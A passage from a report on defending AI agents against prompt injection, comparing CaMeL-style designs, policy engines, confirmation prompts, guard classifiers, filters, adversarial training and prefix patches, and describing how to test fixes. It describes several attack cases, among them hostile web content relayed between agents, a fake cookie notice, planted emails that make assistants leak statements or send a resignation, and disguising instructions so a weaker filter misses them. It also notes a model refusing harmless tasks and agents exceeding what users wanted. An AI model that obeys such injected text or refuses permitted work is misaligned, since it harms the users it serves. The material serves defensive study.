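| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% | 36.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% | 24.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% | 2.1% |

With CaMeL on each agent, the attack success rate was at most 0.5% for any model. With multi-CaMeL, no attack succeeded.

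GPT-4.1 completed half as many tasks with CaMeL as without it. The drop was smaller for the stronger models. Claude Fable 5 often refused harmless tasks in this benchmark, perhaps because they resembled a security test. Excluding those refusals, CaMeL reduced its completion rate from 91% to 84%.

CaMeL reduced GPT-5.5's task completion rate by 13 percentage points and prevented no attacks, because none had succeeded without it. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that this may only reflect the attacks in the benchmark, and participants in the Gray Swan competition found successful attacks against every model tested. For a strong model, the main benefit of CaMeL is protection against attacks not yet included in any benchmark, and buyers have little data for judging how much that protection is worth.

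Most of the lost tasks failed because the model had to commit to a program before seeing any results. An ordinary agent can take another step when it discovers it needs one. In a second benchmark, about industrial equipment, an agent sometimes couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead, and the program continued without adjusting for the change.

### Gaps in CaMeL and its successors

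The few attacks that succeeded against individually protected agents all exploited the same gap. One agent read a hostile web page and passed its content to a coordinating agent, which pasted it into an instruction for a third agent. The third agent treated the whole instruction as its user's request. Multi-CaMeL closes this gap by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data, with an interpreter that keeps tool results out of the instructions.

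These experiments used no data policies, so they tested only the protection of the plan. Attacks that tamper with data instead of giving orders are harder to stop. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that such attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time against an undefended agent, 40.7% against a plan-then-execute design and 25.0% against CaMeL without data policies. Data policies help only if untrusted values are labelled correctly, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, 2026) reports cases in which CaMeL's interpreter fails to do this. The failure occurs when untrusted data determines which branch the program takes, and only the branch not taken would have changed the value.

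Nikolaou and colleagues' system, CaMeLoT, checks the program before it makes any tool call. It converts the program into a map of all the paths a run could take, and a standard verification tool then tests rules against the map. One of their rules, slightly simplified, is

AG(send message → recipient trusted).

"AG" means "at every point on every path", so the rule forbids any path on which the agent messages a recipient whose address came from an untrusted source. Other rules can require that an approval come before an action, or that the agent eventually close a ticket it opened. These rules work well against unsafe tool chaining because they cover the whole sequence of calls, whereas an ordinary CaMeL policy is checked at a single call. If a program breaks a rule, the privileged model receives the offending path and can try again. The map simplifies loops, so CaMeLoT may reject some safe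 programs.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, although the planner has to anticipate screens it will never see. The planner's programs averaged 41 tool calls, compared with five on AgentDojo. Of 109 tasks that an unprotected agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed, the protected version completed 31 (28%) on its first attempt. The paper's headline figure of 62 tasks (57%) counts success in any of five attempts.

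An attacker could still influence which branch the agent took. In one test, an advertisement contained a fake cookie notice. The plan already had a step for dealing with cookie notices, so the agent clicked the fake one and went to the attacker's site. A policy on recipients has no equivalent for clicks, because the effect of a click depends on what is under the pointer.

### Google's policy engine

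Rebuilding an agent around CaMeL takes time, and an attack may already be circulating. Google keeps rules for its Workspace assistant in a central policy engine, and staff can change them by editing a configuration. Gavish describes settings for basic tool calls, cleaning links and tool chaining (which calls may follow which). The engine also governs user confirmation, another deterministic defence.

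Google says its Gemini assistant uses two kinds of link cleaning. It does not display images from outside web addresses, which closes the route that EchoLeak used, and it removes suspicious links from its answers using Google's existing service for detecting dangerous sites. Both measures apply even if the model has followed the hostile text.

A tool-chaining rule for the email assistant might be: once a message from outside the company has entered the conversation, the assistant may send mail only to addresses that the user typed or that are in the user's contacts. Its effects would be as follows:

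| What happens | Effect of the rule | Is this what the user wants? |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's message makes the assistant send a bank statement to an unknown address | Blocks it | Yes |
| The user types an accountant's address and asks for the statement to go there | Allows it | Yes |
| The user asks the assistant to send a brochure to everyone who requested one this week | Blocks it for new customers | No |
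| A stranger's message makes the assistant delete appointments | Allows it | No |
| An attacker uses a colleague's hijacked account, and no outside message is present | Allows it | No |

The brochure task fails because new customers' addresses come only from their emails, just as the attacker's address does. The engineer could make an exception for brochures, since they contain nothing secret, but each exception makes the rules harder to check. Deleted appointments need a separate rule.

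Gavish calls quick changes of this kind "point fixes". His example is a regex takedown, in which staff add a pattern that matches the text of a known attack. Point fixes can take effect faster than a retrained model, but some stop much more than others. The sending rule stops every message that uses the same route, while a text pattern is limited to one message and close copies of it.

### Asking the user

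The assistant could also ask the user to approve any email to a new address instead of blocking it. That would let the brochure task go ahead, provided the user reads the request before answering it.

People often approve dangerous commands when an AI agent asks for permission. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent approved 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands were probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had a research company give 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replace one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

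The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic published the study to support replacing prompts with its classifier. But neither point easily explains the fall over the course of a session. Frequent prompts also lead people to turn the protection off. A quarter of interactive sessions in Claude Code began with permission checks disabled.

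Users were much more critical of whole plans, rejecting 39% of them. This suggests asking users for confirmation rarely, and about decisions they can judge. For the email assistant, a useful confirmation prompt would show the full address, the attachment and the message the address came from. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that this is harder on a voice device, and that even a careful user may miss data hidden in an email's text. They also warn against skipping confirmation for mail to the user's coworkers, since an attacker may want to trick a coworker into approving something.

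### Checking each tool call with a model

A second model can review every tool call without tiring a human reviewer, but it can make mistakes. In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model called TS-Guard that receives the user's request, the history of the run and the next proposed call. It decides whether the request is harmful, whether the call is connected to an attack in the history, and whether the call is safe, doubtful or unsafe.

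In a test on 1,220 calls from AgentDojo runs, 352 of them unsafe, TS-Guard caught 89% of the unsafe calls. Its published accuracy implies that it wrongly flagged about 7% of the safe ones. GPT-4o, tested on the same task, caught every unsafe call but flagged about 62% of the safe ones. Qwen3Guard, a filter designed to detect harmful text, caught only six of the unsafe calls yet scored 71% for accuracy, because most of the calls were safe. Comparing such products therefore requires both the share of unsafe calls missed and the share of safe calls wrongly flagged.

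The effect on users also depends on what happens after an alarm. Mou and colleagues ran a GPT-4o agent on AgentDojo with several defences:

| Defence | Attack success rate | User's tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.2% | 26.9% |
| Repeating the user's request after untrusted text | 54.1% | 29.0% |
| LlamaFirewall with TS-Guard, which stops the run | 1.0% | 20.8% |
| TS-Guard with feedback, which lets the agent try again | 1.2% | 42.8% |

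Stopping the run lets an attacker prevent the user from getting a summary by sending a message that sets off the alarm. With feedback, the agent completed about twice as many tasks as when the run stopped, and far more than with no defence, while the attack success rate was almost as low as with stopping. These results are for GPT-4o, an old model, so the size of the effects may not carry over to newer models, but the advantage of feedback over stopping probably does.

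A guard can also be too strict with outside text. *StepGuard* (2026), a later project of the same kind, includes tests for this in which instructions from third parties are helpful.

TS-Guard reads the history, including any hostile text in it, so an attacker may be able to mislead the guard as well as the agent. Anthropic chose the opposite design for Claude Code, as *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains. The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Software removes the tool results, where hostile text usually arrives, and the agent's explanations, which might lead the classifier to a bad decision. The disadvantage is that the classifier often can't determine where an input came from. In the accountant example, it would receive the user's request to send a statement to whoever wrote this morning, but couldn't determine whether the address in the call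 was the right one.

The classifier has a fast first stage and a slower second stage that reconsiders whatever the first one flags. In a sample of 10,000 calls from Anthropic's own staff, the first stage alone blocked 8.5%, which would have been far too many, and the two together blocked 0.4%. Together they missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. They also missed about nine (17%) of only 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user.

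With a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent that made 200 checked calls would have about a 55% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors were independent. To limit the disruption, Anthropic tells the agent why a call was refused and lets it look for another way. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to step in.

Such checks have little room to improve a model that already resists injection. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 attack scenarios ten times each against several agents. None of the 720 attempts worked against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in the checked mode, but the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% without the check. The effect of a check was clearer in OpenAI's Codex agent running GPT-5.6 Sol, where automatic review reduced the attack success rate from 19.0% to 5.8%.

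### Filtering and marking incoming text

The remaining fixes act on text before the model responds to it. Google runs classifiers over emails and files and leaves out those that appear to contain hostile instructions. Anthropic's filter lets such content through but adds a warning for the agent.

A filter has to be fast, so it usually runs on a smaller model than the agent does. Red Hat notes that an attacker can exploit this difference by disguising an instruction so that the larger model can decode it but the smaller one can't. A filter as capable as the agent would remove this difference but make every request slower and more expensive. Red Hat compares these filters to web application firewalls, which block known attacks on websites whose vulnerable code hasn't been properly fixed.

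Blocking known phrases is the weakest form of filtering. A phrase list matches exact wording, but a language model responds to meaning, so a polite request to forward a document may work even if it shares no phrase with any earlier attack. The list also blocks harmless messages, such as a security newsletter that quotes an attack. A longer list blocks more of these messages and still misses attacks that are worded differently.

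*Rapid Response* (2024) aimed to learn more from each known jailbreak. It used a model to generate many variants of a few observed examples, then used those variants to update a filter. Of the five methods compared, which included text patterns, further training of the filter blocked the most attacks, generalised best to new variants and had the least effect on harmless requests.

Companies have since moved towards broader filters that don't need an example of each attack. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters that stopped kinds of jailbreak they had not been trained on, while raising the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by only 0.38 percentage points. Its successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), describes a first stage that takes little compute and checks the model's internal activations, and a more thorough second stage.

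These papers are about jailbreaks, but learning from examples is also part of the defence against prompt injection. Google, for example, holds back some of the variants it generates from its catalogue to test its retrained classifiers on attacks they have not seen. Anthropic strengthened its tool-call classifier after Apollo Research, a safety company, shared a set of successful attacks. On a separate set that Anthropic had never had access to, the strengthened classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

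Marking leaves all the text in place and is meant to show the model where it came from. The application may put tags around an email, encode it in a distinctive way, or repeat the user's request after it. Google adds reminders to ignore hostile instructions in the content. Marking takes little effort and David C recommends it to make attacks harder, but the model can still disregard the marks. *AutoDojo* (2026) groups it with filtering because both act on the surface form of the text, and neither limits what the agent can do. In Mou and colleagues' experiment, repeating the user's request barely reduced the attack success rate for GPT-4o, and for a smaller Qwen model the rate rose from 17.6% to 18.5%.

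### Emergency, lasting repair or added layer

In an emergency, the best fix is one that the team can apply within minutes and easily undo. If the email assistant is sending bank statements to strangers today, the team should switch off sending or restrict it to known addresses. Losing the brochure task for a few days does much less harm than the leak. A filter pattern that blocks the exact message is also worth adding, because attackers often send the same text to many people. The pattern doesn't repair the underlying vulnerability, and it should have an expiry date so that the list doesn't fill up with old patterns that catch only legitimate mail.

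A lasting repair should hold however the attacker words the message. Removing a tool the product never needed does this, and so does a narrow rule on recipients, if customers can live with its side effects. A CaMeL-like design makes most sense for a new product with predictable tasks and a strong model. It is harder to add to an existing product, partly because someone has to describe exactly what every tool returns before the planner can write programs that use the results. Any team considering it should first run its customers' usual requests through a trial version, since the team's completion rate may be far from the benchmark's.

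Classifiers, tool-call checks and marking work better as added layers than as the main defence. They can catch harm that no rule covers, such as the deleted appointments, and they reduce the number of attacks that reach the firmer defences. Asking the user for confirmation is also just an added layer if it happens often, but it can be part of a lasting fix if the user sees it only for the rare email to a new address. If a filter is the only thing preventing a theft, the attacker's chance of getting each new message past it is roughly its miss rate, and the attacker can send more emails with almost no effort.

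## Fixes to the model: retraining and small add-on patches

A rule that stops the email assistant from writing to unknown addresses doesn't stop it from deleting appointments when a stranger's message tells it to. Retraining could help against both attacks, because it targets the model's tendency to follow a stranger's instructions, whatever the instructions are.

A business that rents its model usually has to wait for the developer's next version, while one that runs an open model on its own machines can train it further or attach a small patch. Even a model's developer may prefer a fix other than retraining or patching it. After Britain's AI Security Institute produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports on OpenAI's systems, OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, to others by changing how it enforced its policies, and to the rest by training its classifiers further.

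### From one failure to a training set

Adversarial training further trains a model on attack examples, paired with the desired response or with a reward for resisting. If the team trains only on the recorded email that made the assistant send out a bank statement, the model might learn to ignore only that email. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem on a larger scale at OpenAI. Collections of attacks from human red teams and real incidents are limited in size, so models quickly overfit to the patterns in them and remain vulnerable to attackers who adapt.

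The team therefore needs many attacks across many ordinary tasks. Wallace and colleagues reuse the tasks that train their models' general abilities. They interrupt a task at a tool call and let an attacking model edit one part of the result, such as the body of an email, a calendar description or a region of a web page. Automatic checks reject any attack that a real outsider could not carry out, such as a change to the user's own instruction file. Without those checks, a model might learn to distrust text that really comes from its user.

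Each example also needs a correct response. The email assistant should accurately summarise the genuine messages, without searching for bank statements or sending any mail. Refusing to open the inbox would also be safe, but it's the wrong response because the user would get no summary. OpenAI wants its models either to ignore an injected instruction or to flag it to the user. It trains them on an "instruction hierarchy", which ranks the developer's instructions above the user's and the user's above anything in a tool result.

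The training set should also include inboxes without attacks, and some requests to follow instructions in an email, such as the steps in a colleague's message. If every instruction in the training emails were malicious, a model could get a perfect score by ignoring them all.

*PIPETTE* (2026) lists four ways to train a model on such examples:

| Method | What it does in the email case |
|---|---|
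| Supervised fine-tuning | Makes the correct summary more probable, token by token |
| Preference optimisation | Makes the correct summary more probable relative to the response that sends the statement |
| Distillation | Has the model respond to the hostile inbox, and moves its probabilities towards those of a teacher model that received a clean inbox |
| Reinforcement learning | Has the model attempt the task repeatedly, and strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward |

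A simple reward for the last method needs two checks. Let *u* be 1 if the run completes the user's task and 0 if it doesn't, and let *h* be 1 if the run does what the attacker wanted and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is then

*R* = *u* × (1 − *h*).

A run gets no reward if it summarises the mail but also sends out the statement, or if it refuses to do anything. In *CoER*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) likewise fine-tune only on demonstrations they have verified for both safety and task completion.

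The team has to keep some material out of training to test the result. For GPT-5.6, Wallace and colleagues trained on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested on the stronger half. They also held back one dataset from each type of task, and all tasks in which an agent writes software. Ideally, the tool that generates the test attacks should differ from the one used in training. Otherwise, a model that has only learned the patterns in one tool's attacks will look more robust than it is.

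### The Gemini study

Shi and colleagues' 2025 study, the source of the email example, reports numbers from an early test of this approach. The researchers fine-tuned Gemini on a large set of realistic scenarios in which injected text tried to obtain sensitive information and the correct response was to ignore that text and answer the user's original request. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) calls this process "model hardening" and presents Gemini 2.5 as the result.

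The training cut attack success by an average of 47%. On a fixed test set of 1,799 attack prompts, the success rate fell from 92% to 18%. But one adaptive attack, which adjusted its text to the target model, still succeeded 94.6% of the time.

After the fine-tuning, an attacker who sent those old prompts to thousands of users would therefore succeed about a fifth as often as before, but one who used the best adaptive method would still nearly always succeed. The average of 47% does not show this difference, and a team that had only the stored prompts to test with would have thought the problem mostly solved.

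The training scenarios were also about stealing information, so the results are weak evidence on whether Gemini became less likely to follow instructions in an email to delete a user's appointments.

Google DeepMind reports that hardening the model did not significantly reduce its performance on normal tasks, but says that determined attackers might still find new vulnerabilities. Google therefore uses the hardened model alongside classifiers and system-level safeguards (Google, 2025).

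### OpenAI's Atlas loop

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a repeating cycle of such training. Atlas is a web browser whose agent can click and type on websites for the user.

The cycle starts when an automated attacker finds a new class of injections that work. In OpenAI's example, a user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, and a planted email made it send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI then trains new versions of the agent, prioritising attacks that still succeed, and ships the resulting checkpoint, a saved version of the model's weights. Staff also use records of the attacks to find weaknesses outside the model, and revise monitoring, the safety instructions in the model's context or other safeguards. If real attackers use a new technique, OpenAI can imitate it and put it through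 the same cycle.

By the December 2025 announcement, one such discovery had led OpenAI to release a retrained checkpoint to all Atlas users and strengthen the safeguards around it. The internal attacker has an advantage over outsiders because it can read the agent's full reasoning, which OpenAI keeps private.

OpenAI did not publish an attack success rate from before or after the update. It also did not say how many attacks the new class contained, how long the repair took, or whether the retrained agent had become worse at ordinary browsing. The model and its safeguards changed together, so even a measured improvement would not have shown how much the retraining contributed.

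### Later results from OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI published much more in July 2026, when it described GPT-Red, its strongest automated attacker. It trained GPT-Red and a varied group of defending models at the same time. GPT-Red earned a reward for each valid attack that worked, and the defenders earned one for resisting attacks and finishing their original task. When the defenders learned to stop one kind of attack, GPT-Red had to find another, so the training examples kept getting harder.

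Wallace and colleagues found that defenders trained against an attacker that learned became more robust than those trained against a fixed one. In early experiments with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, which would have made poor training material. Adding defenders with different weaknesses made its attacks more varied.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6. The first result below comes from OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), and the rest come from Wallace and colleagues.

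| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| Direct injections by GPT-Red | 0.05% succeeded |
| Direct injections that imitate the model's own reasoning | The model resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |
| New indirect injections by GPT-Red, in scenarios from the Gray Swan competition | Fewer than 4% succeeded |
| Human attacks from the same competition | None succeeded, after a correction for one grading error |
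| Indirect injections from the strongest half of the attacks, or in datasets and types of task kept out of training | The model resisted between just over 50% and 89%, depending on the test |

The last row is the best evidence of how well the training carries over to unfamiliar attacks and tasks. Grading errors and ambiguous cases account for some of the failures, but the results are still far from 0.05%. The 0.05% figure is the least relevant to the email assistant because it covers direct injections from GPT-Red itself. The comparison with GPT-5.1 spans several model releases, so GPT-Red may not account for the whole improvement.

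GPT-Red was trained less on images and on attacks that unfold over several turns, and in each indirect attack it could change only one tool result or a small set of files. The results therefore provide little evidence about gradual injections like those in *AgentLAB*. Few companies could repeat the training, because it took about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs.

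Anthropic also uses reinforcement learning. It puts injections into simulated web content and rewards Claude for identifying them and refusing to comply. In the tests behind the next table, an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts in each browser environment. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded:

| Model | Model alone | With the original safeguards | With improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
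| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

Replacing Sonnet 4.5 with Opus 4.5 cut the attack success rate from 13.8% to 8.0%, while the improved safeguards cut Sonnet 4.5's rate to 1.9%. If Anthropic had published only the 1.4% rate for Opus 4.5 with the improved safeguards, readers could easily have credited the model with the safeguards' effect. Anthropic says even a 1% success rate is a meaningful risk.

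VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8. Professional red-teamers attacked the model's browser agent in 129 web environments kept out of training, and hijacked it 31.5% of the time without safeguards. In coding tasks, 7.03% of single attack attempts succeeded without safeguards and 2.09% with them. The 31.5% isn't directly comparable with the 8.0% for Opus 4.5, because the attackers and environments had changed.

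The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on browser agents using Opus 5 in 129 scenarios. In a more general test by Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. These are large improvements, but the browser result is for the model running in Anthropic's own software, and that software's safeguards may account for part of it.

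### A patch of 50 artificial tokens

A business that runs an older open model may not want to wait for a retrained one, or may have no replacement that suits its hardware. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much smaller fix called safety policy patching. A vendor trains a short prefix and sends it to customers, whose software adds it to the start of every input.

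The prefix consists of 50 lists of numbers like those the model uses for tokens, but their values need not match any real word. In Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, each list has 4,096 entries, so the prefix contains 204,800 numbers, about 0.003% as many as the model. The prefix file takes up 4.71 megabytes, compared with 13 gigabytes for the model. A customer can undo the fix by removing the prefix.

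Training changes only the prefix and leaves the original model as it was. It requires a second, safer model as a reference, and has two stages:

1. The reference model answers a set of prompts. Supervised fine-tuning then adjusts the prefix so that the patched model becomes more likely to give the same answers.
2. The trainer pairs each preferred answer from the reference model with a worse answer from the original model. Preference optimisation adjusts the prefix to favour the better answer in each pair.

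For the second stage, let *p*₀ be the probability that the original model gives an answer and *p* the probability after patching. If *y*⁺ is the better answer and *y*⁻ the worse one, the patch's progress on that pair is

*r* = log(*p*(*y*⁺) / *p*₀(*y*⁺)) − log(*p*(*y*⁻) / *p*₀(*y*⁻)).

*r* is positive when the patch has raised the better answer's probability by a larger factor than the worse answer's. Training minimises the loss −log σ(β*r*), which falls as *r* rises. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and the setting β controls the strength of the preference.

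Both stages are necessary. Imitation alone left the text fluent but almost as toxic as before, while preferences alone reduced toxicity but caused the quality of the writing to collapse. Arif and colleagues also filter the pairs, keeping only those in which the preferred answer is acceptable on its own and clearly safer than the other. Otherwise, the patch might learn to prefer a harmful answer to a slightly more harmful one.

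They tested patches for toxic language, gender bias and compliance with harmful requests. The table shows one model for each problem, along with the effect of a one-sentence safety instruction.

| Test | Original model | With the instruction | With the patch | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts that produced at least one toxic answer in 25 (Llama-2-7B) | 99.2% | 83.1% | 12.5% | 46.7% |
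| Sentences with gendered words (Vicuna-13B) | 33% | 32% | 0% | 0% |
| Imbalance between the probabilities of male and female words, from 0 to 1 (Vicuna-13B) | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Harmful requests that got an unsafe answer (Mistral-7B) | 70.0% | 57.4% | 0% | 0% |

The patches clearly had an effect, but its size is less certain. In another of the paper's experiments, also with 25 answers per prompt, a toxicity patch on Llama-2-7B left 43% of prompts with a toxic answer, rather than 12.5%.

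The bias results show that a patch can remove a symptom while leaving most of its cause. The patched Vicuna-13B stopped writing gendered words, but the imbalance in its probabilities hardly changed. Some of the text written after patching was also suspiciously uniform. In two published examples, a patched Vicuna-7B gave almost identical descriptions of a friend who likes grey and a friend who likes collecting.

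The patched models scored perfectly on harmful requests, but so would a model that refused everything, and Arif and colleagues do not report how often the patched models refused harmless requests. The patched models did resist three kinds of jailbreak, one of them adaptive, that had succeeded every time without the patch. But the researchers had first made the original models unusually compliant, so there was plenty of room to improve.

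None of the experiments tested prompt injection, and they used models from 2023 and 2024 with only 7 to 13 billion parameters. The method may not carry over to prompt injection. A toxic sentence is usually undesirable whoever asked for it, so a patch can make every answer less toxic. But the email assistant should obey "send the statement to this address" when its user writes it and ignore the same words in a stranger's email. A patch would have to make the model better at telling these two cases apart.

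The method also requires more access than most customers have. Training the prefix requires the original model's weights, because a program must calculate how changing each number in the prefix would affect that model's answers. (The reference model can be a hosted service, because the trainer needs only the text it produces.) Using the prefix means inserting lists of numbers into the model's input, but an ordinary hosted service accepts only inputs such as text and images. If the email assistant runs on a rented model, only the company that hosts the model could install such a patch.

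### Adapters, system prompts and weight edits

An adapter is a small set of extra weights inside a model's layers, which engineers train while leaving the original weights alone. Arif and colleagues compared their patch with a common type of adapter called LoRA, using the same toxicity data and the same two stages on Llama-2-7B:

| Fix | Numbers trained | Reduction in toxicity | Training time | Slowdown in use |
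|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA adapter | 40 million | 73% | 2.3 hours | 24% |
| Smallest LoRA adapter | 2.5 million | 69% | 2.0 hours | 22.5% |
| Safety policy patch | 0.2 million | 69% | 1.7 hours | 2.5% |

The smallest adapter matched the patch's result with about 12 times as many numbers. This is a fairer comparison than the one the paper emphasises, with the ordinary adapter, which is about 200 times larger than the patch. In many products, engineers can also avoid the slowdown by merging an adapter into the model's weights before using it, but they then have to restore the original weights to undo the fix. An adapter might be more promising for prompt injection because it can change how the model processes text at every layer, but this experiment didn't test that.

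Changing the system prompt is much easier, since anyone who runs the application can do it in minutes without access to the weights. The one-sentence instruction had little effect on toxicity or bias but did more against harmful requests. On Llama-3-8B, it cut the share of these requests that got an unsafe answer from 68% to 28%. A longer, more specific prompt might do better, but it would still be a stopgap because the model can disregard it.

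Engineers can also find the weights in a model that seem to produce a behaviour and edit them directly. A related technique, called steering, leaves the weights alone and adds a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal calculations as it runs. Arif and colleagues describe edits to individual neurons as often narrow, brittle and tied to one model. They warn that both techniques can have side effects, but they did not test either.

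Weight editing has a more basic problem as a fix for prompt injection, because nobody can identify weights that make an assistant obey instructions in strangers' emails but don't also help it follow its user's requests.

### Side effects

A model can appear more secure because it does less. OpenAI makes this point about GPT-5.6 and says it checked the model's general abilities and its tendency to refuse legitimate requests. It reports that normal abilities were unaffected, but its announcement gives no figures for these checks.

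General ability tests would miss some of the most likely harm to the email assistant. For example, it might start ignoring a colleague's instructions that the user wants it to follow. The team needs to test such requests separately, preferably with examples from its own customers.

Some fixes do reduce general ability. Arif and colleagues tested their toxicity-patched models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Accuracy barely changed for Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, but it fell from 49.4% to 44.0% for Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model. Its score on the computer security questions fell from 66% to 52%. Aya's patch also suppressed toxicity the most, leaving 1.7% of prompts with a toxic answer.

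The strength of the training also matters. In one experiment, raising β from 0.1 to 0.3 roughly halved toxicity and made the text moderately less fluent. Raising it to 0.7 reduced fluency further but made the text hardly any safer. A team therefore has to choose how much ability to give up, and at the strongest setting the loss may outweigh the added safety.

Fixes can interfere with each other too. Arif and colleagues trained patches for toxicity and gender bias on Llama-2-7B and tried several ways of combining them:

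| Patch | Prompts with a toxic answer | Sentences with gendered words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 66% |
| Toxicity patch alone | 43% | 70% |
| Bias patch alone | 0% | 1% |
| Average of the two patches | 100% | 60% |
| Bias patch trained on top of the toxicity patch, with both in use | 83% | 15% |
| One patch trained on toxicity and then on bias | 58% | 3% |

The bias patch seems to have solved both problems, but its output was so repetitive that Arif and colleagues do not count this as a real improvement in toxicity. Averaging the two patches removed nearly all their benefit. The last two rows used a technique called replay, in which half the training examples in the second round came from the toxicity problem. Even so, both combinations produced more toxic text than the toxicity patch alone.

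Adding a third fix, for harmful requests, made toxic answers more common. When the researchers continued training a single patch, the model answered 94% of harmful requests safely, but the share of prompts with a toxic answer rose to 85%. With three separate patches in a row, the figures were 100% and 93%. The paper concludes that vendors can combine patches by joining them together, but these results suggest that doing so loses much of the earlier protection.

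Full retraining can also make a model lose earlier improvements. Replay partly remedies this too, and Zhang and colleagues use a version of it for prompt injection, training their defender against past attackers as well as the current one. A team can prepare for replay by storing the training examples and correct responses from each case. If it trains the assistant in March to resist attacks that steal bank statements, and in June to resist attacks that delete appointments, the June training should include the March examples.

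## Testing whether a fix works

Suppose the company retrains the model behind its email assistant, puts a filter in front of it, and resends the message that once made the assistant leak a bank statement. This time the assistant only summarises the email. This single result is weak evidence that the fix works, because the attack sometimes failed before the fix too. A proper test runs many attacks several times each, both before and after the change, includes attacks the team didn't use to build the fix, and checks that the assistant can still do its job.

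### The procedure

1. Define a successful attack as an action the system takes, such as sending the statement to an address the user did not choose. Write down in advance what result will count as a pass.
2. Measure the attack success rate before the fix, on the version customers use now.
3. Apply the fix and change nothing else.
4. Run the stored attacks again, word for word. These form the fixed test set, which stays the same for every version.
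5. Run held-out variants, which are versions of the attacks that the people building the fix have never had.
6. Run an adaptive test, in which the attacker adjusts to the repaired system.
7. Run ordinary tasks on the old and new versions, to find out what the fix costs users.

The steps that take the least work come first, so a team can reject a fix that fails on the stored attacks before running the more laborious adaptive test. A busy team will be tempted to skip step 2, but it is the hardest step to do later, because a vendor may withdraw the old version of a hosted model.

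If the fix is a rule in ordinary code, the engineer should also test it without the model. To test a rule that blocks email to unknown addresses, the engineer might try unusual capitalisation, several recipients or a blind copy.

### Counting actions

As with logs, the team should judge the result by what the agent did, because an assistant might forward the statement and then write that it ignored the suspicious message, or write that it will forward the statement and never do so. For the email case, a short program can check every outgoing message for a recipient the user did not choose. The team can also put a unique invented account number in the test inbox and search outgoing messages for it, but that search alone would miss a copy the model had reworded or encoded.

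Gray Swan's public red-teaming competition, described earlier, defined a successful attack more narrowly, counting it only if the agent both performed the harmful action and hid it from the user. This suits a study of attacks that victims don't notice, but it could mislead a team testing a fix. Suppose retraining makes the assistant add a line to its summary saying that it has also sent out a bank statement. Under the competition's rule, the attack success rate would drop to zero, although a stranger would still have the statement. The team should count every theft and separately record whether the user could have noticed it.

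A test of a fix should count the tool calls the model requests separately from those the software carries out, so that anyone who later loosens a blocking rule knows how often the model still requests blocked calls.

### With and without each defence

Google tests defences for its Workspace assistant by simulating attacks on the whole product. According to Gavish, the simulations cover several applications, including Gmail and Docs, and use the same standard set of files and messages each time. To measure the effect of one change, such as an updated classifier or a reworded prompt, Google runs the evaluation with and without it.

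Testing the whole product matters because a defence can do well when tested alone but add little protection in the product. For example, a filter that catches 95% of hostile messages prevents no successful attacks if the model would have ignored all of those messages anyway and follows the 5% that get through.

Switching defences off one at a time also shows which of them a product depends on. In an invented example, 60 of 200 attacks succeed against the unprotected email assistant, 12 succeed with only the filter, 10 with only the retrained model, and none with both. If customers complain that the filter is blocking their newsletters, the team knows that turning it off would raise the attack success rate to about 5%.

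Google keeps adding attack variants to its tests, so comparing a January result with a June result can be misleading. The attack success rate could rise because the attacks got better, even if the product had improved. Testers can avoid this problem by keeping the January version of the product and running it on the June attacks too.

### What 0 out of 200 shows

In the invented example, 60 of 200 attacks succeeded before the fix, or 30%. Allowing for chance, the true success rate for attacks like these was probably between 24% and 37%. After the fix, 0 of 200 attempts succeeded.

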